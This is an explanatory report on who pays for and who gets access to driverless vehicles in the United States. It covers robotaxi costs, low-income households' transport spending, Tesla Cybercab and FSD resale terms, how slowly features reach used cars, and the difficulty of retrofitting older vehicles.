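# Who pays for driverless vehicles and who gets to use them: low-income households, tradespeople and drivers

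## Three ways to get a driverless vehicle, and what each costs

A driverless vehicle drives itself, at least within set areas or conditions, with nobody on board responsible for watching the road. People can buy one, have self-driving equipment fitted to a vehicle they already own, or pay for rides in a vehicle that somebody else owns. A household that buys one must pay for the car and its equipment, while a household that pays for rides needs only enough money for the next fare. The options also suit different people, and one that suits a retired person with no car will be of little use to a plumber who keeps tools in a van.

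### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Driver assistance software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must keep watching and remains responsible. The best-known example is Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), which, despite its name, was still driver assistance in customers' cars in early December 2026.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, is the clearest current example of driverless operation. Its cars pick up passengers with the driver's seat empty, and a remote team helps when the software cannot handle a situation. Waymo's cars are robotaxis, meaning cars in an app-based taxi fleet that is driverless or meant to become so. Some other companies' robotaxis still carry a safety monitor, an employee who sits in the car and can intervene.

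Driver assistance may make a commute less tiring, but the car still needs a licensed, attentive adult at the wheel. So the technology doesn't help people who cannot drive, and a taxi firm that uses it still has to pay a driver.

### What people can get in December 2026

Driverless cars are still mostly unavailable to private buyers, and Tesla has repeatedly changed the date when it expects customers' cars to drive without supervision. Retrofitting means fitting self-driving equipment to a vehicle built without it or with an older version. Fleet companies install their own sensors and computers in other manufacturers' cars, but ordinary owners cannot order that work, and the kits they can buy add only driver assistance.

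Hiring a ride is the way already open to the public. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (*Fortune*, November 2026). The company paused its driverless freeway trips that month, and all its rides have since been on city streets. At that rate, Waymo gives about one ride a year for every five American households.

Most of those rides take place in California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, in Waymo's filings with the state's utilities commission. That was 50 percent more than in September 2025, but only 8 percent above the April 2026 peak. The weekly figure had dropped to around 288,000 in July and August, during an earlier pause in freeway rides.

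Access to robotaxis still depends more on where people live than on what they can pay, because a robotaxi company picks up and drops off passengers only inside its service area, a zone it has mapped. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas with commercial driverless Waymo service on September 1. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that in late October the company was adding that area across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area.

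### Who bears the cost, and who comes later

Economists use "incidence" to mean who ends up bearing a cost, as opposed to who first pays the bill. Suppose a city charges a robotaxi company $1 per trip. If the company responds by raising its fares by 60 cents, riders bear 60 cents of the charge and the company's owners bear the other 40. The split depends largely on what alternatives each side has. Riders with good bus service nearby will switch to it if fares rise much, while riders who have no other way to reach a night shift may have to pay nearly all of the charge.

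Robotaxis can impose losses that aren't included in any bill, even on people who never ride in them. A taxi driver can lose customers to a robotaxi, and a commuter can lose time stuck in traffic behind an empty one.

In a wealthy-first rollout, richer buyers get the technology first and it later spreads to everyone else, as happened with mobile phones. In a wealthy-only rollout, it never spreads beyond them, which has been the case so far with private jets.

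The two rollouts are hard to tell apart in the early years. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 7 percent had ridden in a self-driving car. The share was 12.6 percent in the highest-income households and 3.4 percent in the lowest. They consider this gap consistent with current prices and with the services running in higher-income cities. It would fit either rollout. Which one follows depends heavily on how far the cost of a driverless mile can fall, and for whom.

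### The cost of a mile

The same formula works for a family car, a tradesperson's van and a robotaxi:

**Cost per mile = (purchase price − resale value + finance) ÷ lifetime miles + yearly costs ÷ yearly miles + energy and maintenance per mile**

Finance here means the interest and fees on a loan. Lifetime miles are the miles the vehicle covers while its owner has it. The yearly costs are software subscriptions, insurance and remote support (staff who help the car from a distance). Energy and maintenance cost about the same per mile however far the vehicle travels.

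A hypothetical vehicle costs $50,000 with its self-driving equipment, is bought without a loan and is worth nothing at the end of its use. A private owner who drives it 12,000 miles a year for 12 years covers 144,000 miles, so the purchase price works out at about 35 cents a mile. A taxi fleet that runs the same vehicle 60,000 miles a year for five years covers 300,000 miles, about twice the distance, which brings the purchase price down to about 17 cents a mile.

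Yearly costs per mile fall even faster with heavy use. If software, insurance and support came to $3,000 a year for both vehicles, the private owner would pay 25 cents a mile for them and the fleet 5 cents. The fleet's real cost would be higher, because an insurer will charge more for a car that is on the road all day. Remote support also rises with mileage. Waymo's staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, which Hubbard found was 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. A fleet that doubles its driving would therefore probably need about twice as much help.

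Still, the arithmetic largely explains why fleets get driverless vehicles first. Fleets also save more by removing the driver, because a taxi company stops paying a wage on every trip, while a commuter gains time but saves no wages. A fleet can keep its cars inside a service area, too. It wears out its equipment in a few years, whereas a private owner may still have the same computer and sensors a decade later.

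However, passengers' fares also have to cover empty miles, the miles a taxi or robotaxi drives without a passenger. Hubbard calculated that 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1 percent in the second. At that rate, the fleet's 17 cents becomes about 32 cents for each mile with a passenger, which removes most of its advantage over the private owner's 35 cents. With these illustrative figures, the advantage would disappear once empty miles reached 52 percent.

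California's rate of empty miles may not last. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown summer demand, that cars may have been preparing for service in new areas, or that Waymo was still recovering from the freeway pause. The filings don't show which. Before empty miles rose, the share of miles with a passenger had climbed from 45 percent to around 58 percent as the service matured. Even if the fleet runs half empty, a poor household can use it without having to find $50,000 to buy a vehicle.

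Most people who buy at that price need a loan, and borrowing costs the most for those with the worst credit. On an illustrative $50,000 loan repaid over six years, interest at 7 percent adds about $11,400, or 8 cents a mile over the private owner's 144,000 miles. At 14 percent, it adds about $24,200, or 17 cents a mile.

Poorer borrowers already make larger payments on ordinary cars. The average monthly car loan payment reached $680 in 2025, according to The Century Foundation's *When the Wheels Come Off*, but borrowers in the bottom fifth by income paid $738, or $8,856 a year.

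### What households spend on transport now

American households spent an average of $13,492 on transport in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). That was 16.5 percent of their total spending, second only to housing. About 90 percent of the transport spending went to buying, fueling and running their own vehicles.

In the lowest fifth of households by income, average pre-tax income was $18,125, so the $50,000 vehicle would cost more than two and a half years' income. In the highest fifth, the average was $286,188, and the same vehicle would cost about nine weeks' income.

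In 2024, the fifth of households with the lowest incomes spent $5,105 on transport, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Expenditures* (2025) series. Meyers, Paulin and Thiel, in the bureau's annual report on that year, found that the group's pre-tax income rose by $1,062, or 6.8 percent. This implies an income of about $16,700, of which the group spent about 31 percent on transport. The highest fifth spent $25,378, according to the bureau, but that was only 9.6 percent of their average income of $264,510, a figure from its *Consumer Unit Characteristics* (2025) series. The shares had hardly changed from 2023, when the lowest fifth spent 32 percent and the second-lowest 19 percent, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Cost Burden Falls Significantly for Second-Lowest, but No Other, Income Group* (2024).

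The 31 percent figure needs careful interpretation because most households in the lowest fifth have no earner. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics found that 61 percent had none in 2023, and that about 40 percent had a retired head, single or in a couple, and no other earner. Many such households live partly on savings, and the lowest fifth as a whole spends about twice its recorded income. On figures from Meyers and colleagues, transport took between 14 and 15 percent of the lowest fifth's total spending in 2024, slightly below the 17 percent average for all households. The burden is heavier for people who have to get to work. *The Household Cost of Transportation* (2023), from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, reports that lowest-fifth households with an earner spent 36 percent of their after-tax income on transport in 2022, compared with 25 percent for those without one.

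Car ownership divides the group even more sharply. In 2022, 30 percent of households in the lowest income fifth neither owned nor leased a vehicle, compared with 3 percent in the highest. In the second-lowest fifth, only 12 percent had no vehicle in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Among households in the lowest fifth by income, those with a vehicle spent 38 percent of their after-tax income on transport in 2022 and those without one spent 5 percent, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics found. At the lowest fifth's average after-tax income of $16,337, 5 percent is roughly $800 a year for all bus fares, taxis and other travel. Some households without a vehicle will be spending so little because they skip trips they cannot afford.

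For those who do own a car, a driverless one would cost more. Households in the lowest fifth had one vehicle each on average in 2023. Based on Bureau of Transportation Statistics figures, they spent about $1,600 a year on buying vehicles, $1,324 per vehicle on fuel and $1,411 per vehicle on finance, insurance and repairs, or about $4,300 in all. The $50,000 driverless vehicle, spread over 12 years, would cost nearly $4,200 a year before interest, energy, insurance and repairs.

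## How driverless cars reach the used-car market

Households in the lowest income fifth spend about $1,600 a year buying vehicles. At that rate, they would need almost 19 years to pay for the cheapest driverless car on order in the United States in December 2026. If such a household ever owns a driverless car, someone richer will probably have owned it first. When the household can buy one depends on how long earlier owners keep the car and whether the manufacturer lets the self-driving software transfer to the next owner.

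### What the first buyer can order

The cheapest driverless car is Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater that normally has no steering wheel or pedals. In November 2026, Tesla invited selected customers to order it for $29,990. It is the company's cheapest car, but buyers must also subscribe to Tesla's software for $299 a month after a free first month (Cabral, 2026, *Tesla invites select customers to order their own driverless Cybercab*). The car and subscription would cost about $65,600 over ten years if the fee stays the same (Potter, *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*).

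For an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year and whose car ends up worthless, that comes to about 55 cents a mile before electricity, insurance, taxes and loan interest. Some of the fee replaces bills every car owner has to pay, because it covers roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tires (Muller, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab*). Even so, $3,588 a year is about a fifth of the average pre-tax income of the lowest-income fifth of households, and two and a half times what they spend per vehicle on finance, insurance and repairs combined.

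The Cybercab drives itself only in parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida where Tesla already runs robotaxis. Tesla can redraw those areas after the sale, and an owner whose workplace falls outside the new boundary can't drive there manually. The car also has only two seats, so it can't carry a parent and two children.

Tesla planned to start deliveries in Austin in December. Potter reported that the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is examining how Tesla certified a car without pedals under rules generally written for cars that have them.

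Few Cybercabs will go to private buyers at first. Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice president, said in October that all the cars coming out of the Texas factory were joining the company's own fleet (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*). Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expects the company to keep most Cybercabs even after private sales begin (Hogan, *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*). This matters for the used market because a robotaxi that has covered 300,000 miles in five years has much less life left than a five-year-old family car.

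Tesla does not yet offer unsupervised FSD in customers' cars. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that the company now aims to do so in the second quarter of 2027. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, said the first step would be for owners to add their cars to the robotaxi fleet, which Tesla would manage. The cars would therefore drive without supervision only where the fleet operates. Lambert found that most of the fleet's zones cover small parts of their cities and that the robotaxis largely stay off highways.

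Model Ys will be the first owners' cars to join Tesla's Robotaxi fleet, according to *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026). Tesla has not published what owners would earn or who would insure the cars, so a buyer can't count on robotaxi income to help with the loan.

Other manufacturers are working on "eyes-off" systems, which let the driver look away from the road in certain conditions but require a licensed adult who can take over when alerted. Mercedes-Benz offered the first such system in the United States for $2,500 a year, in its S-Class and EQS sedans, which cost more than $100,000. General Motors announced in October 2025 that its version would arrive in 2028, first in the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV priced at around $130,000. Ford announced in January 2026 that its system would also arrive in 2028, but on the same platform as a planned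 electric pickup costing about $30,000. If Ford keeps to that plan, the technology could reach cheaper new vehicles almost as soon as luxury ones.

### How long a feature takes to reach older cars

Cars last a long time, so a feature that every new car has can still be missing from most cars on the road. The average car or light truck in use in the United States was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to the data company S&P Global Mobility. That year, the average price of a new vehicle passed $50,000. Some low-income households buy new cars, but a household spending $1,600 a year could buy one at the average price only every 31 years.

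The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research group funded by American insurers, found that a new safety feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles on the road (*Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles*, 2024). Crash-avoidance systems started out on a small number of luxury vehicles, which limited their effect on the total number of crashes.

An older HLDI forecast gives a sense of the timescale. FI Magazine's *Advanced Car Safety Tech Will Roll Out Gradually* (2018) reported that HLDI expected 95 percent of registered vehicles to have rear cameras by 2039 and automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a driver fails to react to an obstacle, by 2045. HLDI has updated its forecasts since then, so the exact years will have changed.

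Federal rules have required a rear camera in every new car since May 2018, yet HLDI expected it to take another 21 years to reach 95 percent of vehicles. Price and buyers' tastes have little to do with that wait. Manufacturers had promised to put automatic braking in nearly all new cars by September 2022, 23 years before HLDI expected it to reach the same level. Both waits are long because old cars stay on the road. Most drivers would get each feature well before the 95 percent mark, but people who buy the oldest cars are likely to be among the last.

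Government mandates and safety ratings can get a feature into new cars sooner, as HLDI noted in the forecast that Automotive Fleet also covered. They do much less to get old cars off the road.

For example, suppose a household buys ten-year-old cars, and manufacturers start selling ordinary driverless cars in 2028. Suppose also that driverless cars make up 5 percent of new cars that year, that their share rises by 5 percentage points every year, and that owners scrap them at the same rate as other cars.

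By 2038, 55 percent of new cars would be driverless, but only 5 percent of ten-year-old ones. Half the new models on sale would be driverless in 2037, while people who buy ten-year-old cars would have to wait until 2047 for the same choice.

The wait can be longer for a household that replaced its car shortly before driverless ones came within its budget. A household that buys a ten-year-old car in 2037 and keeps it for six years won't be shopping again until 2043, 15 years after the first driverless cars went on sale. If such households replace their cars evenly over the six years from 2038 to 2043, their average wait is 12.5 years. New-car buyers who also replace their cars every six years would wait 2.5 years on average, so buying ten-year-old cars adds ten years to the wait. The delay could be longer if driverless cars are scarce and hold their value, because a household with $5,000 to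 spend might then have to wait until the cars are 13 or 14 years old.

Software updates could make the delay much shorter. If a car already has good enough cameras and a fast enough computer, its manufacturer can add driverless operation years after the sale, and someone who bought the car used might get it on the same day as someone who bought new. Tesla has promised this to FSD buyers since 2016, but Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that on its October 2026 earnings call the company skipped a shareholder question about upgrading the older computers in its cars.

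### What happens to the software when the car is sold

Self-driving software may not pass to a car's later owners as a rear camera does, because the manufacturer can charge for it separately and switch it off remotely. Tesla's FSD is only driver assistance, but it has been on sale long enough to show how this works in the used market.

For years, buyers paid for FSD once. According to the used-car retailer Recharged, the price was often between $8,000 and $15,000, and the software almost always stayed with the car in a private sale. If the owner traded the car in to Tesla, the company could remove FSD before reselling the car. Electrek's *Tesla’s new FSD push looks like a gross money grab* traces the remote removal of FSD from cars sold at auction back to November 2019. As a result, two used Teslas could look identical even though only one had FSD.

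Tesla stopped selling FSD as a one-time purchase on February 14, 2026, and now offers it by subscription for $99 a month. Shortly before the deadline, it emailed owners urging them to buy and promising that FSD "stays with your Tesla as long as you own it." Electrek took this to mean that the software would disappear when the car was sold, and Kelley Blue Book's *Tesla Reportedly Says If You Buy FSD, You Can’t Sell It* repeated that reading.

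However, Tesla's support page told used buyers that FSD would come with the car if the previous owner had paid for it in full, but that they would need their own subscription if the previous owner had only subscribed. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Transfer Program* makes the same promise for FSD that an owner transfers to a new car and later sells with that car. These two pages of terms are better evidence than a phrase in a marketing email, so FSD that an owner bought outright probably still stays with the car in a private sale. A careful buyer would check that the individual car has FSD before paying extra for it.

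The transfer program took software out of the used market by letting owners who could afford a new Tesla move FSD to it from their old one. Tesla told British customers, who had a similar offer, that the old car would be left with only basic Autopilot, its simpler driver assistance. Whoever bought the old car had to pay for FSD again.

The American program covered cars delivered by March 31, 2026, and Tesla has since closed it. Even while transfers were possible, they could favor the buyers who spent most. InsideEVs' *Tesla Apparently Won't Let Cybertruck Buyers Transfer FSD Without Spending Another $20k* reported in June 2026 that customers who had ordered the cheapest Cybertruck, at $60,000, were learning they could move their software only if they upgraded to a version costing about $20,000 more.

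Subscriptions do help buyers with little cash. A used-car buyer can try FSD for $99 a month instead of paying $8,000 to buy the software, and can cancel when money is short. The monthly payments take nearly seven years to add up to $8,000, so anyone who keeps the car for less time than that pays less by subscribing.

But people who buy ten-year-old cars don't normally pay the new price for anything in them. If a ten-year-old car sells for a sixth of its original price and its $8,000 FSD software loses value at the same rate, the software would add about $1,300 to the car's price. Six years of subscription would cost $7,128, more than five times as much.

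Subscriptions also stop when a car changes hands. Tesla's *Manage Vehicle Ownership* says that removing a car from an owner's account ends all its paid subscriptions and that some upgrades may not transfer. The next owner can subscribe only if the car's computer is recent enough. In Australia, for example, the car must have Tesla's third- or fourth-generation computer, according to the company's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscriptions*.

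The Cybercab's terms are much stricter. According to Muller, owners may not sell or transfer the car without Tesla's permission. Anyone who does faces a penalty of at least $50,000, well above the car's price, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. Owners generally can't lend the car without riding along, although Tesla can allow exceptions through its app. That rule would be especially awkward for a household with only one car.

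These may be temporary restrictions for an experimental product. Tesla set a similar $50,000 penalty for early Cybertruck buyers who resold within a year, to discourage people from buying the truck just to resell it at a profit. While the Cybercab restrictions last, though, owners can resell their vehicles only if Tesla agrees.

Suppose it does agree, and the car has three owners who each keep it for five years. There are no real resale prices yet, so the example assumes that a Cybercab sells for $13,500 after five years and $5,000 after ten, and is worth nothing after 15. It also assumes that the subscription stays at $299 a month.

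| Owner | Car's age when bought | Purchase price minus resale value | Five years of subscription | Average cost per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | New | $16,490 | $17,641 | $6,826 |
| Second | 5 years | $8,500 | $17,940 | $5,288 |
| Third | 10 years | $5,000 | $17,940 | $4,588 |

The third owner buys the car for a sixth of the new price but pays about two-thirds as much per year as the first owner. The subscription makes up 78 percent of the third owner's cost in the table. That cost is $4,588 a year before electricity and insurance, more than the roughly $4,300 that households in the lowest fifth spend on running a vehicle today. Used buyers could avoid most of it if Tesla charged less for the subscription on older cars or sold the software for the life of the car.

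Insurance could add a lot to the cost of owning a driverless car. Tesla requires Cybercab owners to arrange their own, and Muller found it unclear which insurers would cover a privately owned driverless car or how they would divide the blame for a crash between the owner and Tesla. Software support may also end before the car wears out. If Tesla stopped supporting an old computer, the third owner of a Cybercab would be left with a car that can't be driven manually.

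### Who is waiting for a safer car

The people who would wait longest for a used driverless car are also more likely to die on the road. *Trends in Socioeconomic Inequalities in Motor Vehicle Accident Deaths in the United States, 1995–2010* (Harper, Charters and Strumpf, 2015) estimated that adults at the bottom of the education scale died in crashes at 2.4 times the rate of those at the top in 1995. By 2010 the ratio had risen to 4.3, even though crash deaths had fallen overall. The figures are old and measure education instead of income, but the two are closely related.

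Older cars probably account for part of the gap. NHTSA calculated in 2013 that drivers of vehicles 18 or more years old were 71 percent more likely to die in fatal crashes than drivers of vehicles up to three years old. Other likely causes include dangerous roads, lower seat belt use and more walking beside fast traffic. A driverless car would help with only some of these.

If driverless cars cut everyone's risk of death by the same percentage, a group with four times the death rate would avoid four times as many deaths per person. But through the used-car market, the technology would reach the groups with the lowest death rates first and those with the highest last.

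The best evidence that driverless cars can be safer comes from Waymo. In its latest analysis, which *Fortune* reported in November 2026, the company found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Waymo made this comparison itself, but it covers a very large distance.

The result may not carry over to an old car in private hands. Waymo maintains its vehicles, decides where they can go and has staff ready to help remotely. A car's third owner might put off replacing a damaged sensor, as owners of old cars now do with worn tires. The Cybercab subscription includes maintenance, which should help, but Tesla's software and sensors differ from Waymo's and need their own safety record. The 82 percent figure also covers all injury crashes, most of which are not fatal, so it is not an estimate of lives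 saved.

People who never buy a driverless car can still benefit from one. Unlike an airbag, a car that stops in time also protects the cyclist in front of it. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team at Waymo, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists made up more than a third of American road deaths in 2023, according to NHTSA, so this protection could save many lives.

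Driverless cars protect their owners much more than they protect other drivers. Suppose half of a driver's risk of injury comes from their own mistakes and half from other people's, and driverless cars make 80 percent fewer mistakes. If a fifth of the cars on the road become driverless, somebody who still drives an old car faces 8 percent less risk. Somebody who switches to a driverless car also avoids most of the risk from their own mistakes, so their total risk falls by 48 percent.

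The actual gap could be larger or smaller, depending on where the cars go. If early owners live and work in wealthy suburbs, their cars will seldom pass pedestrians in poor neighborhoods. Someone who walks to work downtown, where many driverless cars operate, could gain more than the average driver.

### Do rich early buyers pay for everyone else?

Supporters of selling driverless cars to wealthy buyers first argue that these buyers help later ones. Wealthy customers pay high prices for an imperfect product, and their money covers the cost of developing it. As sales grow, manufacturers learn to make the technology more cheaply and put it in ordinary cars, which eventually reach the used market. On this view, trying to make the first driverless cars affordable to everyone could slow this process.

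Automatic emergency braking followed much of this path. It began on a small number of luxury vehicles, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability and fitment of safety features on registered vehicles* (2017). By 2018 it had spread far beyond luxury cars. Toyota and its luxury brand Lexus included it in 90 percent of the vehicles they produced in the year to August 2018, according to Automotive Fleet, compared with 96 percent for Mercedes-Benz, 87 percent for Audi and 61 percent for Honda.

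Early buyers helped automatic braking spread, but so did an industry pledge. In 2016, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, HLDI's sister organization, called on manufacturers to make the feature standard, and 20 companies eventually pledged to do so. All 20 kept the promise, according to *IIHS, Consumer Reports*, an article on Cars.com, although five, including General Motors and Kia, did so only in 2023. The pledge makes it hard to know how far the market alone would have spread the feature.

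HLDI's older forecast suggests that some features spread quite well without a pledge, while others remain expensive extras for much longer. The institute expected blind-spot monitoring, which the braking pledge didn't cover, to reach 95 percent of vehicles in 2043, two years before automatic braking. It expected adaptive headlights, which turn with the steering, to take until after 2050.

These figures show that the feature spread from luxury cars to ordinary ones, which is the part of the argument that matters most to used-car buyers, but they don't show how much of the development cost early buyers paid or how much of any later price fall was due to those buyers.

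FSD is a less encouraging example of early buyers paying for development. Since 2016, customers have been paying thousands of dollars for a car that would one day drive itself, and in December 2026 they still have to watch the road. The entry price has fallen from as much as $15,000 to $99 a month, but later customers are still buying driver assistance.

Companies and investors, rather than private buyers, are the main source of money for the driverless cars that already carry the public. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, and outside investors paid for most of its development, and anyone in its service area can take a ride without waiting for used driverless cars to go on sale. So even if the first private owners help bring prices down, access for poorer people doesn't have to depend on them.

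Automatic braking also got cheaper as a car lost value, because it was built into the car and later owners paid nothing extra for it. Under Tesla's current terms, a car's third owner pays as much as its first for the $299 driverless-software subscription, even if early buyers have helped make the hardware cheaper.

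## Fitting driverless equipment to vehicles already on the road

A household that buys ten-year-old cars could avoid most of the wait for a used driverless one by converting the car it already has. As of December 2026 this isn't possible, because the kits sold to the public add only driver assistance. Tesla now admits that about 4 million of its cars lack the hardware to drive themselves. It had told customers for years that these cars had it, so they seemed the closest to owning a driverless car.

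### What a driverless conversion needs

A computer can drive a car only if it can operate the steering, brakes and accelerator electronically. Many cars from the past decade allow this. Their power steering uses an electric motor, which parking and lane-keeping software can control. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car in front, can apply the brakes.

Older cars often have hydraulic power steering, in which fluid pressure helps the driver turn the wheel but cannot turn it alone. An installer would have to add a motor to the steering column. The average American car dates from about 2013, when adaptive cruise control was still mainly an option on expensive models. Some very recent cars are also hard to convert, because their computers reject commands from parts the manufacturer hasn't approved.

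A driverless car also needs backup systems, because nobody on board is ready to take over when a part fails. If 100,000 converted cars each cover 12,000 miles a year, and a steering motor fails once in a million miles, the fleet will have 1,200 failures a year. In a car with driver assistance, an attentive person can usually take over, because the steering wheel is still mechanically linked to the front wheels. A driverless car needs a second motor. If the two motors fail independently and equally often, both will fail within the same mile about once in 800 years across the whole fleet.

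In a converted old car, the two motors might well share a battery and some wiring. If faults in those shared parts cause 1 percent of the failures, 12 cars a year will still lose all powered steering. A safe conversion therefore also needs a second power supply, separate wiring, a second way to brake and a second computer that can stop the car. Waymo's cars have these backups, but most ordinary cars rely on the driver instead.

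Sensors are easier to add, though a driverless car needs many more of them than an assistance kit does. A kit can work with a forward-facing camera and the car's own radar, but a driverless car has to detect a cyclist on any side, even when mud covers one of its cameras. Morris (2016), in *Tesla Probably Won’t Offer Autonomy Upgrades for Existing Vehicles*, reported that Tesla went from one camera to eight when it announced its self-driving hardware.

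Each sensor then needs calibration, which means measuring exactly where it points so that the software can combine its data with data from the other sensors. If a camera points one degree off, the software will place a car 300 feet away about five feet to one side of its true position, nearly half the width of a highway lane. A factory mounts the cameras in the same place on every car, but a workshop has to allow for old collision repairs, replacement windshields and sagging suspension, all of which can change the angle.

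A kit that works in one car model has to be tested again in another, because models differ in weight, stopping distance and steering response. If the testing costs $20 million per model, it adds $100 to each kit for a model with 200,000 customers and $10,000 for a model with 2,000. Testing costs more per kit for old cars because they are spread across two decades of models, with fewer of each left every year. Fleet companies keep this cost low by choosing a few new models and fitting kits to thousands of identical cars.

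Someone also has to accept liability for crashes, and with driver assistance the driver does. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, such as the manufacturer or the software developer, legally responsible for how an authorized self-driving vehicle behaves. A kit maker in that position would have to answer for brakes that it didn't design and that the owner may not have maintained. American law also bars repair businesses from knowingly disabling a car's required safety equipment, so an installer who adds a steering motor has to be sure that it doesn't interfere with the airbag.

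Assistance kits are cheap because the car and its driver already supply most of what they need. *Retrofit kit designed to aid autonomous driving* (Deamer, 2018) describes a kit from Kopernikus Automotive, a Berlin startup, that consisted of seven cameras and a computer and was priced at around €3,000. The kit steered through the car's own parking assistant and used the radar from its adaptive cruise control. This kept the price down but ruled out most older cars, which have neither feature.

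### What became of earlier kits

In 2014, Cruise Automation, a San Francisco startup, began taking orders for a $10,000 kit, including installation, for two recent Audi models. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will Cruise Automation Let You Upgrade Your Dumb Car to Supersmart Status?*, the kit was designed to keep the car in its lane and away from the car ahead at up to 80 miles an hour. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel but had to be ready to take over. The kit would work only on highways that Cruise had already checked, and checking each new stretch took hundreds of hours of driving. Kyle Vogt, the founder, said adapting the kit to many different cars would be "no easy task."

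Cruise soon gave up the kit to develop driverless taxis. General Motors bought the company in 2016 and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

Otto, a startup led by former Google employees, made truck owners a similar offer in 2016. Lockwood (2016) reported in *Autonomous by Retrofit* that Otto had fitted its equipment to three Volvo tractor units but had not set a date for sales. He had seen a price of around $30,000 suggested. The system was for interstate highways with clear lane markings. Otto could concentrate its testing because highways make up only 5 percent of American roads. Someone still had to drive the truck to and from the highway.

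A kit at that price makes more sense for a truck than for a car. Over five years, a $30,000 kit costs 6 cents a mile on a truck driven 100,000 miles a year, but 50 cents a mile on a car driven 12,000. Uber bought Otto within weeks of Lockwood's article and closed its self-driving truck program in 2018. Don Burnette, one of Otto's leaders, later co-founded Kodiak, which fits driverless equipment to trucks for freight companies.

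In October 2016, the week Tesla announced self-driving hardware for its new cars, Musk ruled out adding it to older ones, writing that the extra cost was "more than buying a new car." Morris reported that the self-driving package cost $8,000 on a new Tesla, so the equipment was far cheaper to install on the production line than afterwards.

Kopernikus told customers in 2018 that they could reserve its €3,000 kit. It planned to supply business partners first, and the public only after dealing with the regulatory issues. The company later turned to moving driverless cars at low speed around factories and parking lots, where it controls the site and can place sensors around it.

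The best-known kit still on sale comes from comma.ai, a California company. Its founder, George Hotz, canceled a planned $999 product in October 2016 after federal regulators asked for information about its safety. The company later sold the hardware and left customers to install the free driving software themselves.

In November 2025, comma.ai launched the comma four at $999. It mounts on the windshield, plugs into the car's wiring and works with more than 300 models, nearly all of which already have lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control. It can steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. When the old car fails, the owner can move the device to another supported car by buying a new connector instead of a new device. However, most cheap used cars lack the controls it needs.

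### Tesla's Hardware 3 cars

Tesla designed its cars, controlled their software and had already installed cameras all around them, advantages that no kit company could match. If any company could convert old cars cheaply, it would probably be Tesla.

In 2016, Tesla told buyers that "all Tesla cars being produced now have full self-driving hardware," according to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026). On that basis, it sold Full Self-Driving (FSD) for as much as $15,000. When the second-generation computer in those cars proved too weak, Tesla gave FSD buyers its third-generation computer, Hardware 3 (HW3), for free (Quartz, 2026).

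Tesla asked $1,500, and later $1,000, to install the same computer for owners who had not bought FSD. One Model 3 owner who wanted to subscribe for $199 a month, instead of paying $15,000 upfront, won an order for a free replacement computer, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Ordered to Upgrade Owner's FSD Computer for Free*. These prices suggest that a manufacturer can upgrade a car fairly cheaply when the new computer works with the rest of it. Even then, mechanics following Tesla's service manual have to check when a California-built Model 3 was built, because some cars may need an extra wiring part.

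Tesla put its HW3 computer in new cars from 2019 until 2023, and in some German-built cars until early 2024. Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the HW3 computers of customers who had bought Full Self-Driving (FSD), which he called "painful and difficult." But that October the chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that Tesla had not completely given up on making HW3 work.

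On an earnings call on April 22, 2026, Musk said that HW3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD" because it has only an eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, Hardware 4 (HW4, also called AI4) (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move between its memory and its processor each second. It matters because driving software uses large neural networks, and the processor has to fetch their stored values repeatedly as new camera images arrive.

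If a network takes up 2 gigabytes of memory and the processor must read all of it for every decision, a computer that reads 224 gigabytes a second could make up to 112 decisions a second, while one that reads 28 could make up to 14. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about ten inches between decisions with the faster computer and nearly seven feet with the slower one.

Those two speeds come from WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026). When Tesla presented HW3 in 2019, it gave the speed as 68 gigabytes a second per chip, about a third of the later HW4 figure. At the shareholder meeting on December 3, 2026, Musk blamed the larger gap on a flaw in part of the chip that Tesla had licensed from a company he did not name. Electrek calculated that the flaw cuts the real speed to about 28 gigabytes a second. Musk did not say when Tesla had discovered the flaw.

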